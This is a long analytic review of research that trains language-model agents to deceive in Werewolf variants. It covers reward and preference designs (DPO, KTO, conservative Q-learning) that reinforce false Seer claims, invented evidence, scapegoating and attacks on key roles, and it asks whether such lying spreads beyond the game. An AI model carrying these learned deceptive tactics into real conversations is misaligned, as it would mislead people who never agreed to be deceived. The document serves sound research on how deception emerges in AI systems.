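This list includes no reward for a successful kill, even of the Seer or the Doctor, so any targeted elimination the agent learned would have to come almost entirely from its effect on winning. The direct reward for framing is small. A Werewolf is 10 points better off if the village removes an innocent player instead of the Werewolf's partner, which is equivalent to a 1.7-percentage-point increase in its chance of winning. For the earlier agent, the equivalent increase was 8 percentage points in a comparable case with three misled voters.

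Unlike the earlier reward, however, this one gives each Werewolf a small selfish reason to prefer that the village remove its partner rather than itself. A Werewolf loses 10 points if the village removes it but only 5 if the village removes its partner, and in the second case it also keeps collecting points for survival.

### Putting the strategy into the weights

LSPO transfers the computed strategy to Llama by direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. The pairs come from the three candidates that Llama wrote for each speech. The program looks up each candidate's type and uses the regrets to decide which candidate to mark as better. The researchers write that lower regret is preferred, although in the standard method a player should take high-regret actions more often. This may be a slip or a different sign convention, since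 reversed labels would have trained Llama to give its worst speeches, but the agent improved.

For a preferred speech A and a rejected speech B, written in response to the same game record x, training minimises

loss = −log s( β · [ log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)) ] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it was before training, and s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The number β (beta), which LSPO sets at 0.1, controls how strongly the reference copy holds the model back. Before training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the bracket becomes log 4, or about 1.39, and the loss falls only to 0.63, so there is still pressure to widen the gap.

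The formula comes from a result that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. If a model maximises reward r with a penalty for moving away from the reference copy, its probability for each response is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Solving for r shows that β times the bracket equals the difference in reward between A and B, so training can adjust the model directly, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents this as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. LSPO's final step is therefore not strictly reinforcement learning, though rewards from the game still determine which speeches it reinforces. Later work, such as *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), does apply reinforcement learning to the language model itself.

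The preference labels used to train Llama lose some of the computed strategy because they record which speech ranked higher but not by how much. After round 1 of the example, a false Seer claim would beat posing as a Villager in every pair, even though the computed strategy still poses as a Villager 44 percent of the time. Llama could therefore make false Seer claims more often than the computed strategy does. The researchers do not compare how often the trained model and the computed strategy use each type of speech.

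### How the Werewolf's speeches changed

To see what the agent had learned, the researchers collected its speeches from 100 games at each iteration, plotted them as points and interpreted the groups. The Werewolf's first plot has three groups. In one, the agent hides its role or poses as a Villager, and in a smaller one it pretends to be the Seer or the Doctor. In the third, it accidentally reveals that it is a Werewolf.

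Over three iterations, the Werewolves' accidental confessions disappeared. In one new group of speeches, a Werewolf falsely claimed to be the Seer and invented results. In another, it defended the other Werewolf and directed suspicion at a scapegoat. The Seer at first either kept quiet or announced what it knew, but by the last iteration it also asked all the Villagers to vote together against a strongly suspected Werewolf.

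The agent was therefore already posing as the Seer in the first iteration, and it began inventing evidence later. It is unclear whether the first plot shows Llama before any fine-tuning or after one round of it, so it is hard to say how many of the starting strategies came from Llama's original training. The growing number of strategies is also weak evidence, because the researchers add a cluster at every iteration and k-means always returns the number of clusters they specify.

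The group labels are the researchers' interpretation. Embeddings place speeches together when the texts are similar overall, so a group labelled "defending the teammate" may contain speeches that do something else. There are no counts of how often the agent used each tactic, and nobody labelled the speeches without knowing which iteration they came from. The disappearance of a whole group of confessions is still fairly convincing, because it is easy to tell when a Werewolf has confessed.

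The published examples are clear cases of deception. In one, the real Seer correctly identifies the Werewolf. The Werewolf replies that the accuser is lying, claims to be the real Seer, and says it checked the accuser and found a Werewolf. If the others believe this, they will vote out the Seer, so the bluff is also an attempt at targeted elimination. In another, a human Villager offers to let the Werewolves win if they reveal themselves. The agent, playing a Werewolf, calls the offer alarming and asks the village to vote the Villager out.

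### Finding the Seer and the Doctor

The researchers also had the agents guess everybody's role before each vote. Agents from each iteration played 100 games against a fixed opponent, the agent from the third iteration. The Werewolf side improved on every measure:

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying the Seer | 0.61 ± 0.09 | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.08 |
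| Accuracy in identifying the Doctor | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.59 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.07 |
| Win rate | 0.54 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.73 ± 0.11 |

Two further iterations raised the win rate only to 0.76 ± 0.10. The researchers do not define the error margins. If they are standard errors, the gain in win rate from the first to the third iteration is only slightly larger than its uncertainty. The steady rise across iterations makes a real improvement more plausible. The evidence is strongest for the Doctor, where the ranges for those two iterations do not overlap.

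The Seer is easier to find than the Doctor because Seers often announce themselves. Doctors have less reason to, and they can protect a Seer whom the Werewolves have identified. In one of the complete games printed in the paper, the Seer reveals their role on the first day, and the village votes out one of the Werewolves. The other Werewolf attacks the Seer that night, but the Doctor is guarding the Seer, who survives and helps vote out the attacker the next day. A Werewolf who had identified the Doctor could have killed the Doctor first or tried to turn the village against them.

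The researchers do not report how often the agent killed the Seer or the Doctor. Better guesses make targeted elimination possible, but they do not show that it happened more often. The fine-tuning pairs came only from discussions, so this step never directly trained Llama to choose a victim. In the other printed game, the Werewolves kill the Seer on the first night, which can only have been luck. They and one Villager then vote out the Doctor, though neither Werewolf had said anything to suggest that they knew who the Doctor was.

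### Loyalty to the other Werewolf

The LSPO paper describes Werewolves defending each other but gives no example of a sacrifice, although the reward made sacrificing a partner slightly more attractive than before. In the game that the Werewolves lose, four players vote out the first Werewolf while the second votes for an innocent Villager. The second Werewolf's vote could not have saved its partner. That night the Seer checks the Villager and finds them innocent, and the next day the Seer and the Doctor both cite the vote as evidence against the surviving Werewolf. The Werewolf missed a chance to benefit from betraying its partner, since voting against it would have removed the main evidence without changing the result of the vote. However, the players vote at the same time, so the Werewolf could not be sure that its vote would make no difference, and a single game cannot show that the agent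 is generally loyal.

### How much the training added

Two reduced versions of the first-iteration agent give some idea of which parts of LSPO matter. The full version won 54 percent of its games as the Werewolves. A version without fine-tuning, in which the computed strategy chose a type of speech and Llama imitated stored examples of it, won 47 percent. A version in which GPT-3.5, instead of the computed strategy, chose the preferred speeches for fine-tuning won 38 percent. The computed strategy seems to have mattered more than the fine-tuning, but the margins of error are 13 to 16 points.

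There is no result for Llama without any training. ReAct, which relies on prompting alone, won 58 percent of games against the same village, about the same as LSPO after its first iteration. The final LSPO agent won 73 percent and the earlier agent 69 percent, a difference well within the margins of error.

*The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported less favourable results for LSPO as a deceiver. In 500 games with players drawn at random from a pool of agents, LSPO won 72.8 percent of its games as a Werewolf, compared with 79.0 percent for ReAct and 77.1 percent for the earlier agent. On the village side, it did better than the three existing agents it was compared with. In separate games with 16 volunteers, LSPO agents received an average of 0.54 votes per game from the human player, compared with 1.58 for ReAct. That average covers both sides, and honest Villagers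 also try to avoid votes, so it does not measure deception alone. The study used Gemini-2.5-Flash as the language model unless otherwise stated, so it probably tested LSPO's strategy without the retrained Llama.

### Selecting for treachery or for what goes unpunished

The regret formula scores a speech by how well it works against opponents, not by whether it is honest. A false Seer claim gains regret when it does better than the Werewolf's current mix of speeches and loses regret when it does worse. In the numerical example, the Werewolf bluffed less as soon as the villagers became more suspicious.

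The rules of Werewolf limit how much opponents can change the result, though, because werewolves cannot win openly and so will keep using some concealment against almost every opponent. Invented Seer results and scapegoating depend much more on how the other players respond. The village LSPO trained against also improved, its win rate rising from 18 to 27 percent over three iterations, but it still let some obvious mistakes pass.

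One of these mistakes decides the game that the Werewolves win. After the village votes out the Doctor, both Werewolves accuse Player 0 of leading the attack on an innocent person. Player 0 had voted for the Doctor but had not spoken against them, and the Werewolves had cast the other two votes. The game had not revealed the Doctor's role, so a Villager could not have known that the Doctor was innocent. The remaining Villager could have recognised the Werewolves' claim that the Doctor was innocent as a sign of guilt, but instead repeats the accusation and votes with them. A training process that rewards wins would reinforce this bluff even though it was careless.

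Fine-tuning also makes the strategy less responsive to opponents. While the program is computing a strategy, a more suspicious village immediately makes bluffing less attractive. After training, Llama's weights are fixed, and it can adjust only to what it reads in the current game. The researchers could test this by putting the trained Werewolf in a village that always votes out both players when two claim to be the Seer. If it kept bluffing at the same rate until they retrained it, bluffing would have become a habit within the game, even though it was originally chosen only because it worked.

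## Nine-player Werewolf with attacks on special roles marked as desirable

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model using their own written criteria for good play, whereas LSPO derived good play from the rewards of a simplified game. Their system, MaKTO, first trains the model to imitate expert human players. The model then plays against other models, and rules label its moves as desirable or unacceptable. One rule labels a Werewolf's attack on a player with a special role as desirable.

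### Why it matters who dies

In the main version of this game, three Werewolves play against a Seer, a Witch, a Guard and three ordinary Villagers. The Guard protects one player each night, but never the same player two nights in a row. The Witch has one antidote, which saves that night's victim, and one poison, which kills a player of the Witch's choice. The Werewolves win once they eliminate either all three special roles or all three ordinary Villagers.

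In the seven-player game, any innocent player's death brought the Werewolves equally close to victory. In the nine-player game, three deaths are enough if all three victims belong to the same group. If the six innocent players died in random order, the Werewolves would need 4.5 deaths on average, and five in 60% of games. Targeted elimination is therefore part of winning efficiently, although the rules let the Werewolves choose which group to target.

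Human players also target special roles. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) recorded about 18,800 online games for *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*. These games replaced the Guard with a Hunter, who can shoot someone on leaving the game. The Werewolves killed the Witch at night in 55 percent of the games and the Seer in 33 percent. They also cast 16 percent of their votes against teammates to look innocent. A model that imitates people will therefore learn some targeted elimination and some sacrificing of teammates before reinforcement learning begins.

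### Lessons from 17 experts

Ye and colleagues had 17 experienced players annotate 331 games. The players recorded their reasons for each kill, check and vote, and outlined each speech before giving it. The researchers then fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba, to reproduce both the reasoning and the move.

The training set had about 25,000 examples. Roughly 12,000 came from the annotated games, and another 12,000 were general instructions unrelated to Werewolf. A few hundred explained the players' jargon, and 372 were questions and answers based on strategy guides. The guides include advice on how a Werewolf can impersonate the Seer and mislead the village, so the model trained on this tactic before it played any games itself.

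In one published example of what the model had to imitate, Player 7, a Werewolf who speaks last, claims to be the Seer and says that Player 5, who is innocent, is a Werewolf. Player 7 also correctly says that Player 6, their partner, is probably a Werewolf. According to the written reasoning, Player 7 then has to vote for Player 5, because a real Seer would always vote for a Werewolf they had found. The format for speeches begins with the role that the player wants others to believe they have, so the model practised planning lies as well as telling them.

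### Learning from unpaired moves

After the imitation stage, the model played games in which each role went to a model drawn at random from a pool. The pool included fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama, as well as GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the GPT-4 used in the earlier experiments. Training with this variety of models helped a 14-billion-parameter version win 53 percent of its later games on average, compared with 48 percent for one that trained only against copies of itself.

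These games yielded 20,000 labelled moves, 12,000 desirable and 8,000 unacceptable. Direct preference optimization, which LSPO used, needs two responses to the same situation. In a nine-player conversation the same situation hardly ever recurs, and the player makes only one move in it. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only one response and a label.

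For a move y in a situation x, KTO first measures how much training has changed the move's probability:

r = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

As before, π is the model in training and π_ref is the fixed reference copy. The method then minimises one of two losses, depending on the label:

desirable move: loss = λ_D · [ 1 − s( β · (r − z) ) ]

unacceptable move: loss = λ_U · [ 1 − s( β · (z − r) ) ]

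The function s and the number β have the same form as in direct preference optimization. The reference point z measures how far the model has drifted overall from the reference copy, and the two λs set how much each kind of label counts. Ye and colleagues chose 0.7 for desirable moves and 1 for unacceptable ones. Since there were more desirable moves, the two kinds had about equal total weight.

At the start, r and z are both zero, so a desirable move has a loss of 0.35 and an unacceptable one a loss of 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1, the usual default, and z stays at zero. Making the desirable move ten times as likely lowers its loss to 0.31, and making the unacceptable move a tenth as likely lowers its loss to 0.44. But if z rises as much as r does, the loss for the desirable move returns to 0.35. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, this forces the model to learn what makes a move desirable,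 because it makes no progress by changing its behaviour indiscriminately.

In KTO, a move provably has little influence on training once its probability is very much higher or lower than in the reference copy. This limits the harm from wrong labels, which is useful when the labels come from rules of thumb, but it may also keep the model from learning some difficult lessons. Like LSPO's last step, KTO is not strictly reinforcement learning, because it trains the model on a fixed collection of labelled moves and its formula does not include whether the game was won or lost.

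### What counts as a good move for a Werewolf

The labels come from three sources. Rules about roles cover night actions and votes, the village's votes serve to judge speeches, and a strong outside model such as GPT-4o checks speeches against the known facts. These are the rules that matter most for treachery and aggression, together with one for the Witch:

| Move | Desirable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
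| Werewolf's night action | Attacking a special role, from the second day on | Attacking nobody |
| Werewolf's speech | The village does not vote the speaker out | The village votes the speaker out, or more than half of the villagers vote for the speaker |
| Any speech | Agrees with the observable facts | Contradicts them |
| Witch's first night | Saving the victim | Not saving the victim |

The rule about special roles starts on the second day, presumably because a correct choice on the first night would be luck. Neither column lists an attack on an ordinary Villager, even though killing all three Villagers also wins the game. The preference for special roles therefore comes from the designers as much as from the game. They had good reason for it, since a living Seer or Witch can do the Werewolves a lot of damage, but the agent did not have to discover this for itself.

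The rule against skipping a kill also encourages aggression, even where restraint would help a lie. In one annotated game, the Witch points out that a Werewolf posing as the Witch might have to skip a kill. An impostor who claims to have an antidote left needs a night without deaths to make the claim believable. A model trained on these labels learns to avoid skipping the kill.

Speeches are labeled by how the village reacts. A Werewolf's speech is labeled good if the speaker survives the vote, whether or not it was true. The fact check does not prevent lying either, because it covers only what everyone can observe. A speech that describes a living player as dead should fail, but a false Seer claim can pass because roles are hidden.

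No rule covers a Werewolf's vote against a partner, but the speech labels treat each Werewolf's survival separately. If a Werewolf accuses its partner and the village removes the partner, the accuser's speech is labelled desirable and the partner's unacceptable. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, penalised both Werewolves. MaKTO's labels could therefore favour sacrificing a teammate in some situations, but Ye and colleagues do not report how often the agent did so.

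### Labelling moves or labelling wins

The researchers argue that it would be misleading to label moves by who won the game, marking all of the winners' moves as desirable and all of the losers' moves as unacceptable, because both teams make good and bad moves. To test this, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with those labels and another with their own.

The model trained on individually judged moves won 54.5 percent of its games on average, compared with 45.8 percent for the model trained on wins and losses and 49.6 percent for a model that had only imitated the experts. Training on wins and losses thus apparently made the agent worse than no further training. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* reports broadly similar findings, with clearer improvements when the reward targets particular social skills.

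Models can learn these games from results, but marking every move in a lost game as bad is a crude way to use the outcome. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a single reward at the end of a conversation and estimate how much each turn contributed, because spreading the reward over every word of a long conversation makes training unstable. They report that persuasion and other social skills emerged in a negotiation environment and in Werewolf.

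Ye and colleagues compare the two versions of MaKTO by win rate but not by choice of victims. We therefore can't tell whether attacks on the Seer and the Witch increase in the version trained on wins and losses, without a label for such attacks.

### A module that earned points for being believed

Wu and colleagues used their recordings to train an agent that combines a language model with a separate network called the Thinker. The language model summarises what the players say, and the Thinker chooses the agent's kills and votes and outlines its speech. Unlike the network of Xu and colleagues, the Thinker makes its own plans. An outline might have the agent claim to be the Seer and vouch for Player 9, and a language model then turns that outline into a speech.

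The researchers trained the Thinker by imitation of the human games and by reinforcement learning at the same time, in a population of four agents that also played games with their own earlier versions. The Werewolves and the village had separate networks. Because the researchers found disguise much harder to learn than honest play, they gave the Werewolves' network five rounds of training for every one they gave the village's.

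A Werewolf gained 4 points for a win, lost 4 for a loss and gained 1 for each new day it survived. It got no points for a kill, whoever the victim was, but it did get points for deceiving the village players about its role. Each village agent also had to guess everyone's role, so the training program could measure how the agents' beliefs changed. Let δ be the change in the sum of the probabilities that the village players assign to a Werewolf having a certain role. The Werewolf received 4δ if that role was the Seer, 2δ if it was the Witch, and δ if it was the Hunter or a Villager.

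If each of six village players became 10 percentage points more confident that the Werewolf was the Seer, δ would be 0.6 and the reward would be 2.4 points, more than half the value of a win. Players also received half a point for claiming to be on the good side, which is always a lie for a Werewolf. Neither Xu and colleagues nor the LSPO researchers rewarded agents for being believed.

When Wu and colleagues reduced the weight on imitating human examples to zero, the Werewolves completely stopped claiming to be the Seer, the most famous lie in the game. This happened even though the reward gave more weight to belief in a false Seer than to any other belief. The researchers explain that the claim is hard to carry off and hard for reinforcement learning to improve, and that the Werewolves do better with the simpler lie of posing as Villagers. They kept a small weight on imitation to preserve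 the Seer claim.

The Thinker raised GPT-4's win rate as a Werewolf from 74 to 78 percent in one set of games, and GPT-3.5's from 53 to 69 percent in another. As with the earlier agents, some of the improvement may come from fewer blunders. Human judges found no obvious errors, such as a Werewolf confessing, in 67 percent of GPT-4's Werewolf speeches without the Thinker and in 96 percent with the Thinker's outlines.

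When one person joined eight of these agents, the agents won only 63 to 65 percent of their games as Werewolves. Wu and colleagues write that people often suspected the Werewolves, for example because they all voted for the same player. However, comparing these results with the earlier games exaggerates the effect of human suspicion, because the earlier games included villagers without the Thinker, while all the agents in these games used it.

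### MaKTO against other models

Ye and colleagues built their own version of this design, called the Mix agent, and used it as one of MaKTO's opponents. In the main tournament, one model controlled all six players on the village side and another controlled the three Werewolves. Each pair of models played 100 games, with each model playing the village side in 50. The table gives the percentage won by the 72-billion-parameter models.

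| Opponent | MaKTO | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 56 |
| Mix agent | 53 | 55 |
| Smaller imitation-only model | 51 | 43 |

MaKTO's overall average win rate was 61 percent, compared with 55 percent for the imitation-only model and 50 percent for GPT-4o. These averages combine both sides, and each includes an automatic 50 percent for the model against itself. The chance error for a single pairing is about 5 percentage points. MaKTO won 58 percent of its games against the imitation-only model, which suggests that training on labelled moves improved play beyond what imitating experts had achieved. MaKTO had also trained with GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was not a new opponent.

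The Mix agent did well on the village side and badly as the Werewolves. Ye and colleagues attribute the losses to overly aggressive strategies and contradictions in its policy. They do not measure the aggression or say whether it appeared in the agent's kills, votes or accusations, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The losses may also come from their version of the agent, which they trained for the game with a Guard. If their explanation is right, more aggression does not make a better Werewolf, and an agent rewarded for winning should learn to limit it.

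To see how well MaKTO deceived others, the researchers had it play the Werewolves in 50 games against a GPT-4o village and recorded the village's mistakes:

| Behaviour of GPT-4o villagers | Against imitation only | Against MaKTO |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to vote | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Seer's check found a Werewolf | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Witch poisoned an innocent player | 32.0% | 48.0% |
| Guard protected a Werewolf | 33.6% | 34.7% |

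All four changes are in the direction we would expect from better deception, but only the poisonings changed much. If the percentages for the Witch refer to 50 games, the number rose from 16 to 24, a bit more than one and a half standard errors. Poisoning an innocent player especially helps the Werewolves, because the Witch kills someone they would otherwise have to eliminate themselves.

There is no count of how often MaKTO's Werewolves attacked special roles, before or after the labelled training. The Witch's behaviour is the best indication that the labels could have had a strong effect. Playing the Witch against GPT-4o Werewolves, the imitation-only model saved the first night's victim in 58 percent of games, and MaKTO did so in every game. Training may have had a similar effect on the Werewolves' choice of victims, though identifying a hidden Seer is much harder than deciding to use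 an antidote.

Opponents can also exploit the Witch's habit. In a published game against people, the three human Werewolves attacked one of their own on the first night, which these rules allow, and MaKTO's Witch saved him. He then claimed to be the Seer, the Witch sided with him, and the village voted out the real Seer by six votes to three. If the Witch always uses the antidote on the first night, Werewolves can attack a teammate this way without losing him. MaKTO's village recognised its mistake the next day and went on to win.

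### MaKTO against experienced people

Fourteen people, who had each played more than a thousand games, took part in the human tests. MaKTO won seven of ten games as the Werewolves and five of ten as the village. It controlled all three Werewolves, so the deception in those seven wins was entirely its own. With only ten games, however, the result is compatible with a true Werewolf win rate anywhere between about 35 and 93 percent.

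Another 30 games randomly mixed people with several kinds of agents. MaKTO won 62 percent of its games (±8 points), and the people won 54 percent on average. These figures again combine both sides.

The human players also judged whether each of the other players was human or a machine. They were right about MaKTO 48.9 percent of the time, which is about chance, compared with 76.6 percent for GPT-4o and 76.1 percent for the Mix agent. The figure was already down to 53.0 percent for the imitation-only model, so MaKTO's ability to pass as human probably came mostly from copying how people talk. The test shows that MaKTO could pass as a person, not that it could pass as a Villager, though the two are connected because a Werewolf whose speech sounds artificial gives other players a reason to be suspicious.

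### The comparison with poker

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their work shows language models can learn sophisticated deception, but argue that bluffing in Werewolf is an accepted part of the game, as it is in poker, and is "fundamentally different from real-world deception". This is reasonable as far as the players are concerned, since they have all agreed to a game in which others may lie to them. But it leaves open how training has changed the model, which might tell similar lies to people who have not agreed to be lied to.

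All the MaKTO experiments took place within Werewolf, and none checked whether the trained model had become less honest on ordinary tasks. Evidence on that question has to come from other work. In the test furthest from the training setup, the Hunter replaced the Guard and the model was not retrained. MaKTO averaged 56 percent in that version, compared with 51 percent for the imitation-only model, so some of its skill carried over to a slightly different game.

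Such a test matters more for MaKTO than for the Thinker or Xu and colleagues' agent, because MaKTO's training changed the weights of a general-purpose language model. The general instructions used during the imitation stage may have helped preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, but the 20,000 labelled moves that followed all came from Werewolf.

Ye and colleagues write that these abilities should remain confined to games, which suggests that they do not regard the separation as guaranteed. They have released their code and data, so other researchers could train the same model and compare its honesty before the imitation stage, after it, and after training on the labelled moves. The comparison would show whether any change came from learning from human players to impersonate the Seer or from the later training on what the village failed to punish.

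## One Night Werewolf, where a player's side can change

In the games described so far, players always know which side they are on and stay on it. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a shorter variant of Werewolf, cards change hands during the night, and players belong to the side of the card they hold at the end. In *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent for this game that decides before every speech whether to be honest or deceptive.

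### One night, one discussion, one vote

Five players share eight cards: two Werewolves, two Villagers, a Seer, a Robber, a Troublemaker and an Insomniac. Each player looks at one card, and three cards stay in the middle. The night actions then follow in a fixed order, and none of them kills a player. The Werewolves look for each other. The Seer looks at one player's card or at two of the middle cards. The Robber may swap cards with another player and then looks at the new card. The Troublemaker may swap the cards of two other players without looking at either. Last, the Insomniac checks their own card.

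After three rounds of discussion, everyone votes once. The player with the most votes dies, as does anyone tied for the most, unless nobody gets more than one vote. The village wins if at least one Werewolf dies, even if innocent players die too. If a player holds a Werewolf card and no Werewolf dies, the Werewolves win.

A Robber who takes a Werewolf card joins the Werewolves and knows it. The player who lost the card now belongs to the village but still believes they are a Werewolf. The Troublemaker can also move players from one side to the other without anyone noticing.

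### How close this comes to betrayal

The Robber comes closest to changing allegiance in these games, but the swap lacks much of what makes changing sides treacherous. The Robber chooses a card without knowing what it is, so joining the Werewolves is usually an accident. The swap also happens before anyone has spoken, so no teammate has yet had a reason to rely on the Robber. A Robber who becomes a Werewolf then deceives the village as any other Werewolf does.

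Jin and colleagues also base each player's reward on their final role, so a Robber who took a Werewolf card but stayed loyal to the village would lose reward by helping it win. This teaches an agent to serve its current side without having to weigh an old loyalty against a new one.

Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, produced more harmful disloyalty without swapping cards or training anything. They told one player in ordinary eight-player Werewolf to keep its role but pursue the other side's goal. In games played by the model Qwen 3.5, one disloyal Villager cut the village's win rate from 70 to 33 percent. A disloyal Seer generally did the most damage, because the rest of the village needs the Seer's information. The players' private reasoning changed clearly with their goals, but their public statements showed little of this change. These villagers did rely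 on the traitor, but the traitor was following an instruction, so this is role-play.

### An equilibrium in which partners vote for each other

Jin and colleagues first analysed a three-player game using perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium for games with hidden information. Such an equilibrium consists of a strategy and a set of beliefs for every player. Each player's strategy must be the best available at every point where they act, given their beliefs and the others' strategies. In every situation that the players' strategies can lead to, the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities.

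Players 1 and 2 start as Werewolves and Player 3 as the Robber. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the analysis counts a vote in which nobody dies as a draw worth 0. In one equilibrium without discussion, the Robber swaps with Player 1 or Player 2 with equal probability and then votes for the player it robbed, while Players 1 and 2 vote for each other.

| | Robber swaps with Player 1 | Robber swaps with Player 2 | Average payoff |
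|---|---|---|---|
| Who dies | Player 1 | Player 2 | |
| Player 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Player 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Player 3 | +1 | +1 | 1 |

Player 1 cannot do better by voting for the Robber instead. If Player 1 lost the card, the other two vote Player 1 out. If Player 2 lost it, each player gets one vote and the game is a draw. Player 1's average payoff therefore falls from 0 to −½, and the same holds for Player 2. The Robber would also win by keeping its own card, as long as the other two kept voting for each other. But if they knew it never swapped, they could vote it out together, so the possibility of a swap protects it.

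In this equilibrium, the Robber always takes a card from one of the two partners, so they are on opposite sides by the time they vote for each other. Neither knows which of them has changed sides. Their votes therefore look like mutual betrayal, but they are cast against an opponent.

For the game with discussion, suppose the Robber's speech leaves both original Werewolves believing with probability α (alpha) that it did not swap. Jin and colleagues find an equilibrium of the vote in which each of them votes for the Robber with probability

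q = (1 − 2α) / 2α

and the Robber's expected payoff is

1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²)

The formulas apply only when α is between ¼ and ½, with some further limits on how the remaining probability is divided.

| Belief that the Robber did not swap (α) | Chance that each original Werewolf votes for the Robber | Robber's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 1 | −1 |
| ⅓ | ½ | ¼ |
| ½ | 0 | 1 |

The Robber does best when the others think it equally likely to have swapped or not, whatever it actually did. Its payoff depends on what they believe, so a true statement has no advantage over a false one that produces the same belief. The Robber already had a payoff of 1 without discussion, so in these equilibria talking can at best preserve its advantage. The analysis shows that persuasion matters in this game, but not that lying helps the Robber. It also takes the beliefs as given, without explaining which statements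 would produce them or why the others should believe a player who gains from persuading them.

### Six tactics and 120 games by GPT-4

Jin and colleagues sorted speeches into evidence, accusation and defence, each in an honest and a deceptive form. An honest speech agrees with what the speaker knows or believes, and a deceptive one contradicts it. Before each speech, a language model predicts everyone's role, including its own. A small trained network takes the discussion and these predictions as a list of numbers and picks one of the six tactics. The language model then writes the speech, with an instruction to follow that tactic. For deceptive evidence, the instruction is to provide misleading information.

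To gather training data, the researchers had GPT-4 play 40 different deals three times each and choose its own tactics. Each of the 120 games had 15 speeches, for a total of 1,800 decisions. For each starting role, the table gives the percentage of speeches that were deceptive. The totals are sums of the published figures.

| Starting role | Deceptive evidence | Deceptive accusation | Deceptive defence | All deceptive |
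|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 39.1 | 24.2 | 11.9 | 75.2 |
| Robber | 12.0 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 22.7 |
| Insomniac | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| Villager | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Seer | 1.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Troublemaker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The Robber and the Insomniac lie more than the rest of the village, and Jin and colleagues point out that only these two can discover that they have become Werewolves. A rough calculation supports this explanation. A Robber who always swaps with a random player takes a Werewolf card two times in seven. If those Robbers lied as often as Werewolves and the other Robbers as rarely as Villagers, Robbers would lie in about 23 percent of their speeches, almost exactly the observed rate. The same reasoning gives about 9 percent for the Insomniac. GPT-4 therefore seems to have changed its behaviour as soon as its card changed, before any training in the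 game.

### Learning from a fixed set of games

Playing new games with a language model during training would have been too slow, so the researchers used conservative Q-learning, which learns from a fixed collection of past decisions. The network estimates Q(s, z), the total reward to expect after choosing tactic z in situation s. For each recorded decision, training reduces

loss = ρ · [ log Σ exp Q(s, z′) − Q(s, z) ] + ½ · [ Q(s, z) − target ]²

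where z is the tactic that GPT-4 chose, the sum runs over all six tactics z′, and the target combines the reward received with the estimated value of the next situation. The second part fits the estimates to the results of the games. The first part is log 6, or about 1.8, when all six estimates are equal, and it shrinks towards zero as the estimate for GPT-4's choice rises above the others. This stops the network from overrating tactics that GPT-4 hardly ever tried.

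Jin and colleagues set ρ (rho), the weight of the first part, at 4, which pulls the policy towards GPT-4's behaviour. GPT-4 tended to lie as a Werewolf, so the trained policy probably got much of its deception from GPT-4. According to the paper's appendix, the reward depended only on the result, with 1 for every speech in a won game and −1 for every speech in a lost game. This crude kind of labelling made the MaKTO agent worse. The data set was also small for the amount of training. Over 500,000 updates on 32 decisions each, the network was trained on the average decision almost 9,000 times and could have memorised many of them.

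### What the trained policy chose

Jin and colleagues do not report how often the trained policy chose each tactic in each role. They give three examples and compare each with an agent that made the same kind of guesses about roles but had no tactic to follow.

In one example, the agent is a Robber who has taken a Werewolf card from Player 4. The policy chooses deceptive evidence, and the agent poses as the Seer and vouches for Player 2. The agent without a tactic openly says that it swapped cards with Player 4. In another example, the Robber has taken the agent's Werewolf card, so the agent now belongs to the village. When the original Seer accuses it of being a Werewolf, the policy chooses a deceptive accusation. The agent then works against its own side by claiming to be the Seer and accusing the real Seer of being the Werewolf.

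In the remaining example, the agent plays the Seer and makes a deceptive accusation against Player 2, which GPT-4 never did as the Seer in the training games. Jin and colleagues praise this as concealment that keeps the agent's options open. It could equally be a mistake, because a Seer who misleads the village wastes the information that makes the role valuable. The accusation is the clearest sign that training produced deception absent from the data, but it is only one speech.

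The paper also includes a complete game in which the Robber becomes the only Werewolf. The Robber claims to be the Seer and to have seen that Player 5 is the Insomniac. The real Insomniac, Player 2, objects. In the next round, the Robber admits that it is not the Seer and that it swapped cards with Player 4. It dies in a tied vote, and the village wins.

### Trained choice against prompted choice

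The most useful comparison is with an agent whose language model chooses among the same six tactics on its own. In the three-player game, the researchers measured NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to their best reply while the others kept their strategies. It is zero at an equilibrium. In a separate five-player test, each agent used Google's Gemini model and played as Player 3 against four agents without tactics.

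| How the agent chooses a tactic | NashConv with Gemini | NashConv with GPT-4 | Wins against Gemini players | Wins against GPT-4 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 1.23 | 1.37 | 40% | 32% |
| At random | | | 37% | 32% |
| Language model chooses | 1.17 | 1.33 | 62% | 37% |
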